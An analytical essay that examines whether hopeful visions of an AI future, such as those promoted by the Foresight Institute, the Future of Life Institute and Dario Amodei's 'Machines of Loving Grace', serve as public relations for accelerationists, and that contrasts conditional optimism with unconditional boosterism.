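# Hopeful AI Futures as Advocacy and Their Use by Accelerationists

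## Background: existential hope, techno-optimism and accelerationism

Existential hope is the prospect of a future far better than the present. The term also refers to the work of describing such a future so that people will aim for it. It is a counterpart to "existential risk", the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Since 2018 two nonprofits, the Foresight Institute and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), have used podcasts, contests, courses and fellowships to encourage hopeful visions, meaning essays, stories, scenarios and films that depict a desirable future with advanced artificial intelligence.

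Critics of the AI industry distrust pictures of a wonderful AI future. They say these pictures serve as public relations for the companies building AI, repeat the message of accelerationists (people who want technological change to go faster and who today mostly want nobody to slow AI down), and are shaped by the wishes of whoever pays for them. The advocates answer that their optimism is conditional, and that the future can be very good if people steer the technology well.

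### Where the phrase comes from

The term "existential hope" began as a by-product of an attempt to define existential catastrophe in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), a four-page report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Extinction alone seemed too narrow a definition. If a totalitarian regime took over the earth, allowed no escape, and lasted for thousands of years until a supervolcano killed everyone, most of the harm would have come with the regime, long before the eruption. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, had covered such cases by including the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential in his definition. But if the regime left a slight chance of escape, humanity's potential would be reduced without being destroyed, and it is unclear whether Bostrom's definition would apply.

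Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore switched to expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise gets nothing, so expected value is 50. A regime that cuts the chance to 5% reduces expected value to 5, which is a catastrophe even though escape remains possible. If people escape and the chance returns to 50%, expected value rises tenfold. They call an event that causes such a rise an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Existential hope, in their sense, is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

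The report's argument does not involve AI. Its examples are the origin of life and, more tentatively, the rise of multicellular life and intelligence. The report also does not recommend describing attractive futures, a practice that became part of existential hope later. In the report, the people seeking existential hope are those trying to make the world robustly ready for whatever obstacles come, and their work is hard to distinguish from much ordinary work on risk.

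Allison Duettmann, who worked at Foresight, launched the website existentialhope.com in 2018, taking the name from the Oxford report. Writing for the educational website Clearer Thinking, Moore (2018) counted 24 topic pages on the new site, ranging from AI to economics, with readings and suggested actions. Duettmann told him that "sublime futures are within our reach — if we reach for them". One page covered nuclear war, runaway AI and other threats, and listed organisations working against them.

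### Foresight and FLI

Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to advance science and technology "for the benefit of life". Duettmann is now its chief executive. Existential Hope has become one of the institute's programs. Beatrice Erkers co-founded and directs it, and it supports seven early-career fellows a year. *What if the future could actually be good?*, an introduction to the program's newsletter, defines existential hope as the belief that humanity can build a future in which it flourishes, and adds that "great outcomes aren't guaranteed". Philosophers had used the term for a chance that they could in principle calculate, but the program uses it for an attitude that a newsletter can encourage. The hope is still conditional, since according to Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast* page, the future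 could be much better than today "if we steer it wisely".

The podcast's guests come from different camps. Those listed on the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* page include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discusses how ordinary citizens dealt with a deepfake crisis, and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis discusses how AI "learned to be a villain from Hollywood".

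FLI, founded in 2014, is the less likely sponsor of optimism because it is best known for its warnings. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and that July it urged the US Congress to regulate such systems immediately. Yet it adopted Duettmann's phrase early. *Planning for Existential Hope* (Conn, 2018) presented an FLI podcast on the theme, with Duettmann among the guests. FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, complained there that people had worked on making technology powerful but neglected "the steering and the destination".

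The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists the institute's later projects, including a screenwriting competition, a worldbuilding course with Foresight and a site of 13 AI scenarios, some good and some bad. It also lists Foresight's *AI Pathways*, which sketches two futures. In one, AI remains a controllable tool. The other follows d/acc, the programmer Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up defensive and decentralising technologies rather than others.

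The Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest best shows what such a project requires of participants. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the announcement, told entrants to imagine the year 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. In this scenario there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and "the future is looking bright". Entrants had to supply a year-by-year timeline, two short stories, a piece of art or other media, and answers to a set of questions, starting with how their world had kept AGI safe and controlled.

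The organisers held the contest to encourage people to think more positively about the future and to find policy ideas, new collaborators and better messaging. They wrote that vivid pictures of danger can turn people against a technology altogether, and that a promise to reduce the danger does not give a listener "a good reason for tolerating any level of risk in the first place". A picture of the benefits might. A critic could easily cite this passage, because in it an organisation known for its warnings explains that hopeful pictures can help people put up with risk. But FLI called for a pause fourteen months later, so the new messaging did not commit it to letting AI development continue uninterrupted.

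One commenter under the announcement worried instead that the contest would become a tool for self-deception. Whether AI goes well depends partly on facts nobody can choose, such as how hard it is to make the systems safe. Entrants who must arrive at a bright 2045 will tend to assume those facts are as favorable as possible. It would be like preparing for COVID in January 2020 with stories in which the virus was mild. This objection concerns accuracy, so it would apply even if nobody in the AI industry read the entries.

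### Accelerationism and its strands

Accelerationism has quite separate origins, in French philosophy and, later, British theory blogs. Nick Land, the British philosopher who supplied much of its vocabulary in the 1990s, begins his short history, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, with feedback. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature stable by correcting every drift. Land argues that commerce and industry do the reverse, because each stimulates the other's growth and nothing returns the system to a stable state. He takes the instruction to "accelerate the process" from Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who wrote it in 1972. He calls mankind the process's "temporary host, not its master," and does not claim that people will benefit from it.

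The name "accelerationism" came much later. *A Marxist heresy?*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, traces it to a 2010 book by the theorist Benjamin Noys, who meant it critically. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-wing version that would keep technological acceleration but get rid of capitalism. Land thought the two inseparable and dismissed the project. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) finds that the left-wing strand has since become more sober, while right-wing accelerationism persists in two very different places, the violent far right and the technology business. Members of the violent far right use the word for attacks meant to hasten social breakdown, a usage that has little to do with AI.

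"Unconditional accelerationism" came after the left-wing manifesto and before accelerationism reached the technology business. Writers often attach the label to Land, and Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) reproduces an encyclopedia summary that makes it his own strand, but Land credits the idea to a younger generation of writers. One of them, Edmund Berger, argues in *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017) that planning or steering a society requires seeing its parts and settling them into a stable arrangement. He uses an example from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who built small self-adjusting machines. Four of them, wired together, found a balance in a couple of seconds, but by extrapolation a hundred would need far longer than the age of the universe. Berger concludes that because modern societies keep growing more complex, collective control of them, by the left or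 the right, will become all but impossible.

The extrapolation is weaker than it looks because it describes fully interconnected machines that reach a balance by chance, and a government doesn't need anything like that to license a product. But the argument does clarify what "unconditional" means. The *U/Acc Primer*, a reading list from the same circle, says the other strands place "conditions" on accelerationism by tying it to a political goal or group, while the unconditional version studies the process without them. The *Primer* also complains at length about readers who reduce this position to "gotta go fast".

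Unconditional boosterism, by contrast, is the promotion of a technology as good whatever anyone does to steer it. Berger claims only that collective steering will fail and makes no promise about the result, so someone could accept his whole argument and still dread what is coming. Neither position leaves much reason to regulate, which may be why people confuse them.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is far more cheerful. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022, to a mixture of approval and bafflement. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has put much of its effort into AI risk. A founding text from that July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argues from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture free energy and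 turn it into entropy. Life does this well, intelligence does it better, and capitalism is a kind of intelligence because it moves resources to whoever uses them best. A footnote credits Land with a similar view. The text concludes that people should speed the process up and that regulators should stay out of it, since they work with crude models of a chaotic, only partly observable system. The text professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so minds need not remain human.

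The inference is weak because, even if the physics is right, a tendency in nature does not imply that anyone should help it along. A reader commenting below the piece gave the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nitrogen back.

Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He is a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Andreessen (2023) argues that technology and free markets are the source of nearly all material progress. Techno-optimism in general is the milder view that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad, and many people hold it without wanting to speed up technological development. Andreessen does want to speed it up, writing "We believe in accelerationism." He describes "existential risk" as one of the names used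 by a long campaign to demoralise society, and lists Land and the accounts of two e/acc founders among his patron saints. His firm re-released a 2023 podcast episode about the manifesto on 1 January 2026.

Land is an odd influence for techno-optimists to claim, because he looks forward to a future without people. Andreessen's manifesto borrows his phrase "techno-capital machine" but says the machine "serves us", which is close to the opposite of what Land thinks. In *The No-Human Future*, the philosopher Vincent Lê argues more broadly that both the violent and the techno-optimist accelerationists have got accelerationism wrong.

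### The charge, in four parts

By late 2026 more than a billion people use AI, and the strongest systems complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The companies that build them raise vast sums on expectations of what AI will do next, while legislators argue over how tightly to control it. When investors fund these companies and voters weigh AI policy, they are now partly judging a picture of the world in 2045.

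The critics start from there. In Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025), hype is a structural part of an economy that venture capital dominates, and a means by which capital "tries to write our destinies". Tech Policy Press' *Future Fatigue* presents hype as having taken the place of hope, and quotes the promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of shared prosperity "to a degree that seems unimaginable today". In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, effective altruism and e/acc alike put a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses. These attacks fall on companies, investors and the ideologies around them. To carry them over to a nonprofit's podcast or story contest takes further argument, and that argument contains four separate claims:

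1. Hopeful visions function as promotion. They raise support, money or political room for AI development, whatever their authors intended.
2. Hopeful visions share content with accelerationist writing.
3. Accelerationists have co-opted hopeful visions: they have taken up the ideas or the language for aims of their own and dropped what made them distinctive.
4. Funders shape what the visions contain.

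A critic can be right about any one of these and wrong about the other three.

A hopeful story can promote AI without any involvement from accelerationists. For example, a novelist with no grants and no friends in technology might write about a village clinic that uses a slow, heavily licensed AI. No accelerationist would have written the book or would quote it, but it would still promote AI if readers finished it more willing to see AI in their own hospital.

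Two groups that admire the same authors can write similar things without copying each other or being asked to by a donor. Andreessen's patron saints include the physicist David Deutsch and the writer Kevin Kelly, and the Foresight Institute, in its staff profile *Beatrice Erkers*, lists both men as guests on the Existential Hope podcast. What the two groups write may also have no effect on the public.

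A hopeful vision can be co-opted only if it differs from the position it is used to support. Suppose a lobbyist at a hearing reads out a scenario's passage on cured diseases, leaves out the strict regulator that made the cures safe, and convinces nobody. The lobbyist has still co-opted the scenario, even though the scenario promoted nothing and was never accelerationist. Andreessen treats Land in the same way. Critics therefore cannot fully maintain both that hopeful visions are co-opted and that they share accelerationism's content. If the visions were already accelerationist, accelerationists would have nothing to strip out.

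Funders can push these visions in any direction. A donor who favours regulation, for example, might insist that every scenario include a strong regulator. The resulting visions might be useless to accelerationists and to companies seeking investment.

The four claims also need different evidence. Comparing two texts can show that they share content, but only a study of readers can show how either text affected public opinion. Co-optation can be traced through quotations, and what they omit matters most. Grant records identify who paid, but showing that the money changed what anyone wrote requires further evidence, such as a donor's instructions or a change in the work after the money arrived.

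## When does a hopeful vision work as public relations?

The claim that hopeful visions promote AI is the broadest of the four, and critics who make it can mean three different things. A vision can be promotional in its author's intent, in its function or in its measurable effect. Suppose a woman photographs a beach for her own album, and years later the local tourist board prints the picture on a poster. She never meant to promote the town, but her picture now serves that function. To find out whether the poster brought any extra visitors, the board would have to count them.

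Intent means that the author, or whoever commissioned the work, wants to win support for AI development. Evidence of it can be found in briefs, budgets, emails and admissions, and companies and investors that pay for optimism campaigns produce plenty. FLI's contest announcement also contains some, in its remark about tolerating risk. The remark shows an intent to persuade, but hardly an intent to help the AI companies, which FLI later asked to pause. An author can sincerely believe in a hopeful vision and still intend to win support with it.

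A hopeful vision can work as public relations whether or not its author intended it to. To show that it does, a critic has to find out who passes the text on, to whom, and whether they are asking for support, money or political leeway for AI development. Critics often argue from the content alone, which shows only how the text could be used.

A hopeful vision works as public relations only if people who read it end up more willing to fund, permit or use AI than similar people who read something else. Researchers have begun to run experiments that test hopeful messages this way.

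A hopeful vision that works as public relations reflects badly on its author only if the author intended that effect. A forecaster who predicts a wet week helps to sell umbrellas, but nobody accuses her of working for the umbrella trade. Critics who call a vision "public relations" imply that its author intended to promote something, but their evidence is mostly about the vision's function.

### The critics' argument

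A full recent version of the argument is in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a 2025 attack on the way AI companies talk about AGI. The institute studies the industry and is hostile to much of it. It describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments", a prize so large that any present cost looks worth paying, and it finds in such talk a "market-boosting function". Extended to hopeful visions in general, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

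1. Pictures of the future attract money and political room.
2. Hopeful pictures of AI make its development look desirable or inevitable.
3. The companies developing AI gain from this.
4. So hopeful pictures of AI are promotion.

### Do pictures of the future attract money?

Hopeful visions often work as public relations. Researchers in the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, treat predictions as actions and study the effects a promise has before anyone can know whether it is true. A promise attracts money to pay engineers, and the engineers and their backers then have reasons to keep promoting it.

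Researchers used a hopeful vision to seek funding when they named the field of AI, and the practice is now routine. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) traces the term "artificial intelligence" to 1955, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and other computer scientists introduced it to present a research program at Dartmouth and seek funding for it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, many investors now tell founders outright to describe their product as ambitiously as possible, since a founder who doesn't may not survive a competitive funding round.

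Governments also pay for visions of the future. AI Now Institute recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars. The program won funding because it promised new military capabilities and business opportunities, and partly because of fear that Japan would dominate AI. It failed to meet its own goals, so a vision of the future doesn't have to be accurate to raise money.

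The political room that a hopeful vision creates is harder to document. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change anyway. On this reasoning, the country should build data centres quickly because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. Schmidt is plainly using a hopeful picture to excuse a present harm, but the institute doesn't show that any legislator changed a vote because of it.

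Some market researchers go further and hold that a new technology needs hype to win attention, funding and allies against its competitors, as Bourne (2024) reports in *AI hype, promotional culture, and affective capitalism*. Bourne takes her definition of hype from two of them, Geiger and Gross, who say it happens when heated public discussion of a technology draws investment that lets the technology develop. This definition excludes hopeful visions that draw no investment, so studies that use it can't show how often hopeful visions attract money. The money may also produce some of the hype. The host of Tech Policy Press' *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* remarks that the trillions going into AI both require hype and cause it. If so, a boom in hopeful visions may partly result from the investment.

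These cases also differ from a story contest in that the founder and the Dartmouth scientists attached their visions to a request for funds, while a short story about 2045 comes with no such request. Someone else can still use such a story to raise money, but that has to be shown for each story.

### Do hopeful pictures make AI look desirable or inevitable?

Presenting AI as desirable gives people a reason to want it, while presenting it as inevitable implies that what they want hardly matters. Critics of the industry focus on the claim of inevitability. AI Now Institute argues that companies present AGI as something a rival will build if they don't, and that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use.

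Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, gave the usual account of how a vision could gain that kind of force. She calls a vision of a desirable future a "sociotechnical imaginary" when people hold it collectively and perform it in public, institutions stabilise it, and it rests on a shared understanding of the social life that science and technology can bring about. Such a vision turns up in budgets, school lessons and laws, and people may stop noticing that it is one vision among several. Most hopeful visions fall well short of this. For example, a few judges and readers have seen the winning entry in a worldbuilding contest, but no ministry has based plans on it.

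Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, applied Jasanoff's concept to arguments about AI risk. They took one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop its development, supplied one. Andreessen's manifesto stood for accelerationism. The third was the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms such as bias and exploitation. They put the same questions to each text under four headings:

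- the future society it describes
- the social groups that win or lose there, and the values it stresses
- the place of AI in the larger history of science and technology
- how far people can still change the course of events

MIRI fears extinction, Andreessen wants endless growth, and DAIR wants technology that answers to marginalised communities, which may also refuse it. But Oldenburg and Papyshev judge all three texts deterministic, because each camp presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. They find the same thinking in the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and in the 2023 US executive order on AI, which used the amount of computation behind a system to trigger regulation. A 2025 order from the next administration described AI as a race for global leadership, which they see as a shift towards accelerationist rhetoric. They conclude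 that deterministic stories narrow the range of policies that governments consider.

This isn't enough to support the critics' case. If the most pessimistic camp and the industry's own critics also write as though the future were fixed, then a sense of inevitability is not particular to hopeful writing. The word "deterministic" is also too broad. A dentist who says that a tooth will rot unless she treats it is not a determinist, and MIRI's text makes the same kind of conditional prediction. Oldenburg and Papyshev set out to investigate how the three camps construct AI's future as inevitable, so the finding was partly built into the question. Their sample contains one text per camp and nothing from Foresight or FLI. They establish a resemblance between some texts and some laws, but they acknowledge that the largest gap is how these ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media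 or some other channel, and they leave that to future interviews.

They summarise a more relevant earlier study, in which Bareis and Katzenbach read AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four governments describe AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such promises make it hard for a country to change course, because investments then require returns. Institutions hold these visions and act on them, as Jasanoff's definition requires. But the visions are also government strategies, written by people with budgets, and it would take further evidence to show that hopeful essays or stories had any part in them.

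A reader may find a future desirable without crediting AI development for it. Someone who reads the novel about a village clinic with a slow, heavily licensed AI may want the AI, the licensing, or both.

### Do developers gain?

Whether a hopeful vision works as public relations depends on what it makes readers want. A vision that increases support for licensing has a downside for developers. A vision in which AI remains a controllable tool, like one of the two futures in Foresight's *AI Pathways*, is poor advertising for a company trying to build AGI. Visions that only make people feel better about AI probably help developers, but the benefit spreads across the whole industry, so no single company has much reason to pay for a story that helps its rivals equally.

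If all three premises hold for a vision, they show only that it functions as public relations. It helps raise support for AI development, as the forecast helps sell umbrellas, but we can't infer from this why anyone wrote it.

### *Machines of Loving Grace*

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay is a hard case for both sides. As chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, he has an obvious interest in the subject, but he raises the charge of propaganda himself in the opening paragraphs.

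In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and says that in five to ten years it could defeat most diseases, lift billions of people out of poverty and revive liberal democracy. He reasons, for example, that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing and genome sequencing, drive most progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast as today. He also expects limits to remain, because cells grow at their own speed, clinical trials take time, some data do not exist, and some systems are too chaotic to predict.

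Before any of this he gives four reasons why he and Anthropic had said so little about the benefits of AI:

- **Leverage.** Market forces will deliver the technology and many of its benefits anyway, he thinks, whereas the risks depend on what people do. An hour spent on risks therefore achieves more.
- **Propaganda.** A company that dwells on the benefits can sound like a propagandist or seem to be distracting people from the downsides. He adds that too much "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what you own, is bad for the soul.
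- **Grandiosity.** He dislikes hearing AI leaders talk like prophets who will lead their people to salvation.
- **Science fiction.** Talk of uploaded minds and space exploration makes the subject feel unreal to most people, and it brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

He wrote the essay anyway because he thinks fear is not enough to motivate people and "we need hope as well". He argues that they need something to fight for that could lead them to set aside their squabbles and face the dangers together.

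So Amodei does intend to persuade, but readers immediately disagreed about what he wants to persuade people of. On the forum LessWrong, under a post titled *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter suspected that he had asked himself what would help in "building a positive narrative for AI with the average person". The commenter pointed out that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Anthropic's website or on Amodei's, while he had written a long and very readable essay on health, poverty and peace. Another replied that Amodei had raised existential risk in written testimony to Congress and had signed a public statement about it. An Anthropic employee wrote that, as far as they knew, everything in the essay honestly reflected what Amodei believed. That answers an accusation of lying, but the first commenter objected mainly to what Amodei chose to include and leave out, which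 can be very selective even if every sentence is true.

The same commenter mocked the idea that Amodei would soon follow up with an equally thorough account of the dangers. He did follow up, fifteen months later. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that January on a 38-page sequel in which he warned that humanity may lack the maturity to handle the power AI will give it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the sequel was consistent with everything Amodei had said before. This counts against the theory that he wanted only good news to circulate, although it can't show what he intended in 2024.

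One LessWrong commenter, defending Amodei's essay, noted that it assumes somebody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue, and that the solution is cheap enough for nearly every developer to adopt. Amodei openly sets the problem aside, writing that if the AI is unaligned, "we're back to talking about risks". But another commenter thought that most readers would miss how much the scenario assumed. This commenter expected AI to far surpass human experts within the essay's five to ten years, so a future this orderly would require either a massive effort to slow AI down or surprisingly slow progress.

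In terms of expected value, the objection is that Amodei describes the value of a good future at length without estimating its probability. Lottery advertisements similarly show the yacht and leave out the odds, though the comparison is a little unfair to him. He writes "if everything goes right" more than once, and he ends by admitting that he doesn't know whether such a world is realistic and that reaching it would take a huge struggle. The charge that he conceals the uncertainty is therefore weak, but the objection is stronger as a prediction that readers will remember the good future better than the caveats.

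His remark about leverage may matter more. He writes that the development of AI "seems inevitable" unless the risks derail everything. That omits the possibility that people might decide to stop or slow it, and critics say the purpose of such talk is to exclude that possibility.

The most useful passage for an AI company is about foreign policy. Amodei describes a strategy in which a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for powerful AI and gains a clear advantage over its rivals, even if only temporarily. A government that adopted this plan would have good reason to help American AI companies move fast. In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark called the strategy fundamentally flawed, arguing that if the United States races China to AGI, only the machines will win. Tegmark's institute, FLI, funds hopeful visions, so he can't have been objecting to hope in general.

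Losey's *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’* called the essay a breath of fresh air and emphasized that a scientist known for caution, even gloom, was now speaking optimistically. For at least one reader, then, Amodei's record of warnings made his optimism more persuasive. AI Now Institute cited the essay's image of geniuses in a datacentre in its account of how AI companies use AGI in marketing.

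None of this measures the effect of a hopeful vision. Anthropic sells products as well as publishing an inspiring essay, so nobody can tell from the money it raises how much the essay contributed.

### Fear as a sales pitch

Amodei worried that hope from an AI company would sound like marketing. Some critics say the same of his warnings. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a widely read post. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, replied in an October article for Fortune that such a warning could be both sincere and marketing (*AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, 2026). He grants that the risks may be real, but argues that companies with enormous valuations need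 to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. He therefore considers the warnings from Coxon and Amodei part of the sale, "intentional or not". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues more bluntly that predictions of disaster generate press coverage and impress potential investors.

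Serazio also reports a finding that fits his thesis badly. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In these commercials, AI organises a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. Companies seem to promote convenience when they pay to reach customers. He could plausibly answer that companies use doom to attract investors rather than customers, but he would need evidence about investors to support that claim.

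An older version of the charge comes from Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, who discussed it in Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. He coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's inflated claims and exaggerates them further. The critic believes, without checking, that the product will transform the world, and adds only that the results will be horrible. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies the word to FLI's 2023 letter calling for a pause, whose dramatic claims the press repeated and inflamed, so FLI has drawn suspicion for spreading fear as well as hope.

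The charge of criti-hype is narrower than Serazio's because it applies only when the seller's claims are inflated. A critic who repeats a true claim and worries about it is well informed. The UMBAU article dismissed the letter's central claim as nonsense and described ChatGPT as a text generator that had no idea what it was doing. That judgement is much harder to defend now that the strongest systems are so capable. Serazio's charge doesn't have this problem, because he never assumed that the technology was weak.

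But his version may be too broad to give anyone a reason to object to a particular text. If hopeful and frightening visions both promote AI, it is hard to think of a vision that wouldn't. Even scorn may promote it. Bourne draws on the media scholar Devon Powers, who holds that a backlash against hype can prolong the hype. On that view, the AI Now Institute's attack on AGI promotes AGI, and so does Serazio's article.

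Critics could reply that hopeful and frightening visions both portray AI as immensely powerful, and that this portrayal may be what raises money, with the mood making little difference. This version of the charge is coherent, and it exempts descriptions of AI as modest, useful and often wrong. But it is no longer a complaint about hope, because it would apply to anyone who makes large claims about what AI can do, including people who want governments to ban it.

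The same warning might convince an investor that AI is powerful and a voter that it should be illegal, though critics also tend to assume that AI companies' funding, public support and political freedom rise and fall together. FLI's letter may well have advertised the industry to investors, but the companies would have lost a good deal of freedom if governments had done what it asked. Whether the letter was promotion on balance depends on the size of each effect, which nobody can work out from the wording.

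### What would test the charge

An experiment could test when a hopeful vision works as public relations. Researchers would randomly give each reader one of five texts: a hopeful vision in which a strict regulator keeps AI safe, the same vision without the regulator, a warning about the same AI systems, a neutral description of what they can do, or an article on an unrelated subject. Besides members of the public, the readers should include investors and legislative staff, because they control the money and political freedom available to AI companies. Researchers would then ask all the readers whether they would invest in an AI company, accept a data centre nearby and support a licensing law.

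If the vision works as public relations, its readers should be more favourable to development, or less favourable to restrictions, than readers of the flat description. If the two groups give similar answers, and both are more favourable than readers of the unrelated article, the claims about capability caused the difference and the hope added nothing. If readers of the vision are more supportive of licensing but no more favourable to AI, that vision does not work as public relations. The version without the regulator would show whether readers notice the conditions.

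Outside the laboratory, a critic can look at what companies do with hopeful visions. A company that finds one useful can easily present it to investors or give it to legislators before a vote. If companies did this often, it would be evidence that the visions work as public relations, and the evidence would be stronger if they regularly cut the passages about regulation. If companies didn't use the visions, that would be weaker evidence against the idea, since a popular film could change the public mood without any company's involvement.

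## Conditional and unconditional optimism

An author whose hopeful vision includes a strict regulator is claiming that AI will cure diseases if somebody supervises it closely. Cutting the regulator removes that condition and leaves the claim that AI will cure diseases. Advocates of existential hope say they make the conditional kind of claim, so their defence depends on keeping the condition.

Conditional optimism is the belief that a good outcome is attainable if people do certain named things. It can be hard to distinguish from unconditional boosterism, because nearly every hopeful text contains an "if", and some of these conditions rule nothing out.

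### Presents and treehouses

The economist Paul Romer distinguishes two kinds of optimism in *Conditional Optimism*, which he wrote in 2016 and reissued in 2018. He compares complacent optimism to the feeling of a child waiting for presents, and conditional optimism to that of a child who is thinking about a treehouse and knows it will take wood, nails and help from other kids.

Romer was discussing a puzzle about natural resources. Over two centuries, the amounts people extract each year have grown a hundredfold or more, yet prices show no long-run tendency to rise. Extraction methods improved so easily that progress looked free. Romer argues that progress does have a cost, because it comes from things people do, but that the cost is tiny compared with the benefit. Small incentives can therefore produce a lot of invention. Policy affects what people invent, so it matters more than older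 theories implied.

Emitting greenhouse gases is free in the market, so fossil fuels are too cheap, and finding cheaper ways to extract them makes the problem worse. In a 2018 Marketplace interview, *Why Nobel Prize winner Paul Romer sees economy huge innovation machine*, Romer called fracking an amazing set of discoveries but said the same effort would have been better spent on solar power. He proposes a tax on greenhouse gases that starts very low and that the government commits to raising. Inventors would anticipate the increases and stop working on extraction. Eventually the tax would be so high that nobody paid it, because nobody would need to emit greenhouse gases.

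So Romer's condition requires fewer inventions of some kinds as well as more of others. The treehouse analogy doesn't cover this, because a child who wants a treehouse has no reason to discourage anyone from building.

Romer also thinks that pessimism breeds denial and apathy, while conditional optimism "brings out the best in us". His only evidence is the failed predictions of the 1970s, when the Club of Rome warned that the world was running out of fossil fuel. He expected other countries to follow if the United States led on climate, but thought it would be hard to get the United States to lead. If it never does, nobody can test his prediction. A conditional optimist who doesn't say how likely the condition is can stay optimistic however bad the news is.

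### How good, and how likely?

Romer doesn't say exactly how good a future has to be before optimism is justified. The philosopher John Danaher sets a threshold in *Techno-Optimism*, where a techno-optimist has to believe that good outweighs bad, now or in the future, and that technology is a large part of the reason. He rejects a looser definition on which an optimist merely expects improvement. If life were mostly bad and the only future change were an extra ice cream each week for everyone, life would improve, but expecting that improvement wouldn't make someone an optimist.

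Danaher then separates strong, moderate and weak versions of techno-optimism, and notes that people can mix them:

| | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the good outweighs the bad | By a long distance | By a moderate distance | Marginally |
| How sure the optimist is | Certain | More likely than not | It is possible |
| What technology contributes | It is necessary and sufficient | It is important | It is important but not decisive |

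The strong version of techno-optimism holds that technology is sufficient for a good future, which would make steering it unnecessary. Danaher thinks this version is indefensible, partly because nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead. He also points out that devices depend on institutions, because a society has to generate ideas, select some of them and turn those into things. Markets select ideas that make a profit, democracies select popular ones, scientists select those that survive testing, and regulators select those that fit the rules. None of them selects an idea because it will help the good to prevail. He concludes that techno-optimism is most credible when it is "conditional upon social institutions".

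He defends a modest version of optimism. He argues that it is at least possible that technology will help the good to prevail, and that whether it does depends to a meaningful extent on what people do collectively. He also argues that believing this makes people more likely to help bring that about, so they should cultivate the belief and act on it.

The third claim matters most for groups that publish hopeful visions, and it has the weakest support. Danaher cites studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence their health tended to do better, perhaps because they felt less stress and looked after themselves. But a patient who looks after herself gets the benefit, while someone who spends her evenings campaigning for AI regulation gives up her own time for a benefit everybody shares, and hope may not be enough to get her to do it. Danaher says the attitude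 has to spread from individuals to whole societies, but the studies don't show that it can.

### The distinction in numbers

The distinction is easier to use when stated in probabilities. Let G be a good outcome, such as a future in which AI has greatly improved most people's lives and there has been no catastrophe. Let A be a steering action, such as requiring developers to license and test their most powerful systems before release. P(G given A) is the probability of the good outcome if people take that action, and P(G given not-A) is its probability if they don't.

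- The conditional optimist holds that P(G given A) is well above P(G given not-A).
- The booster holds that both are high and nearly equal.

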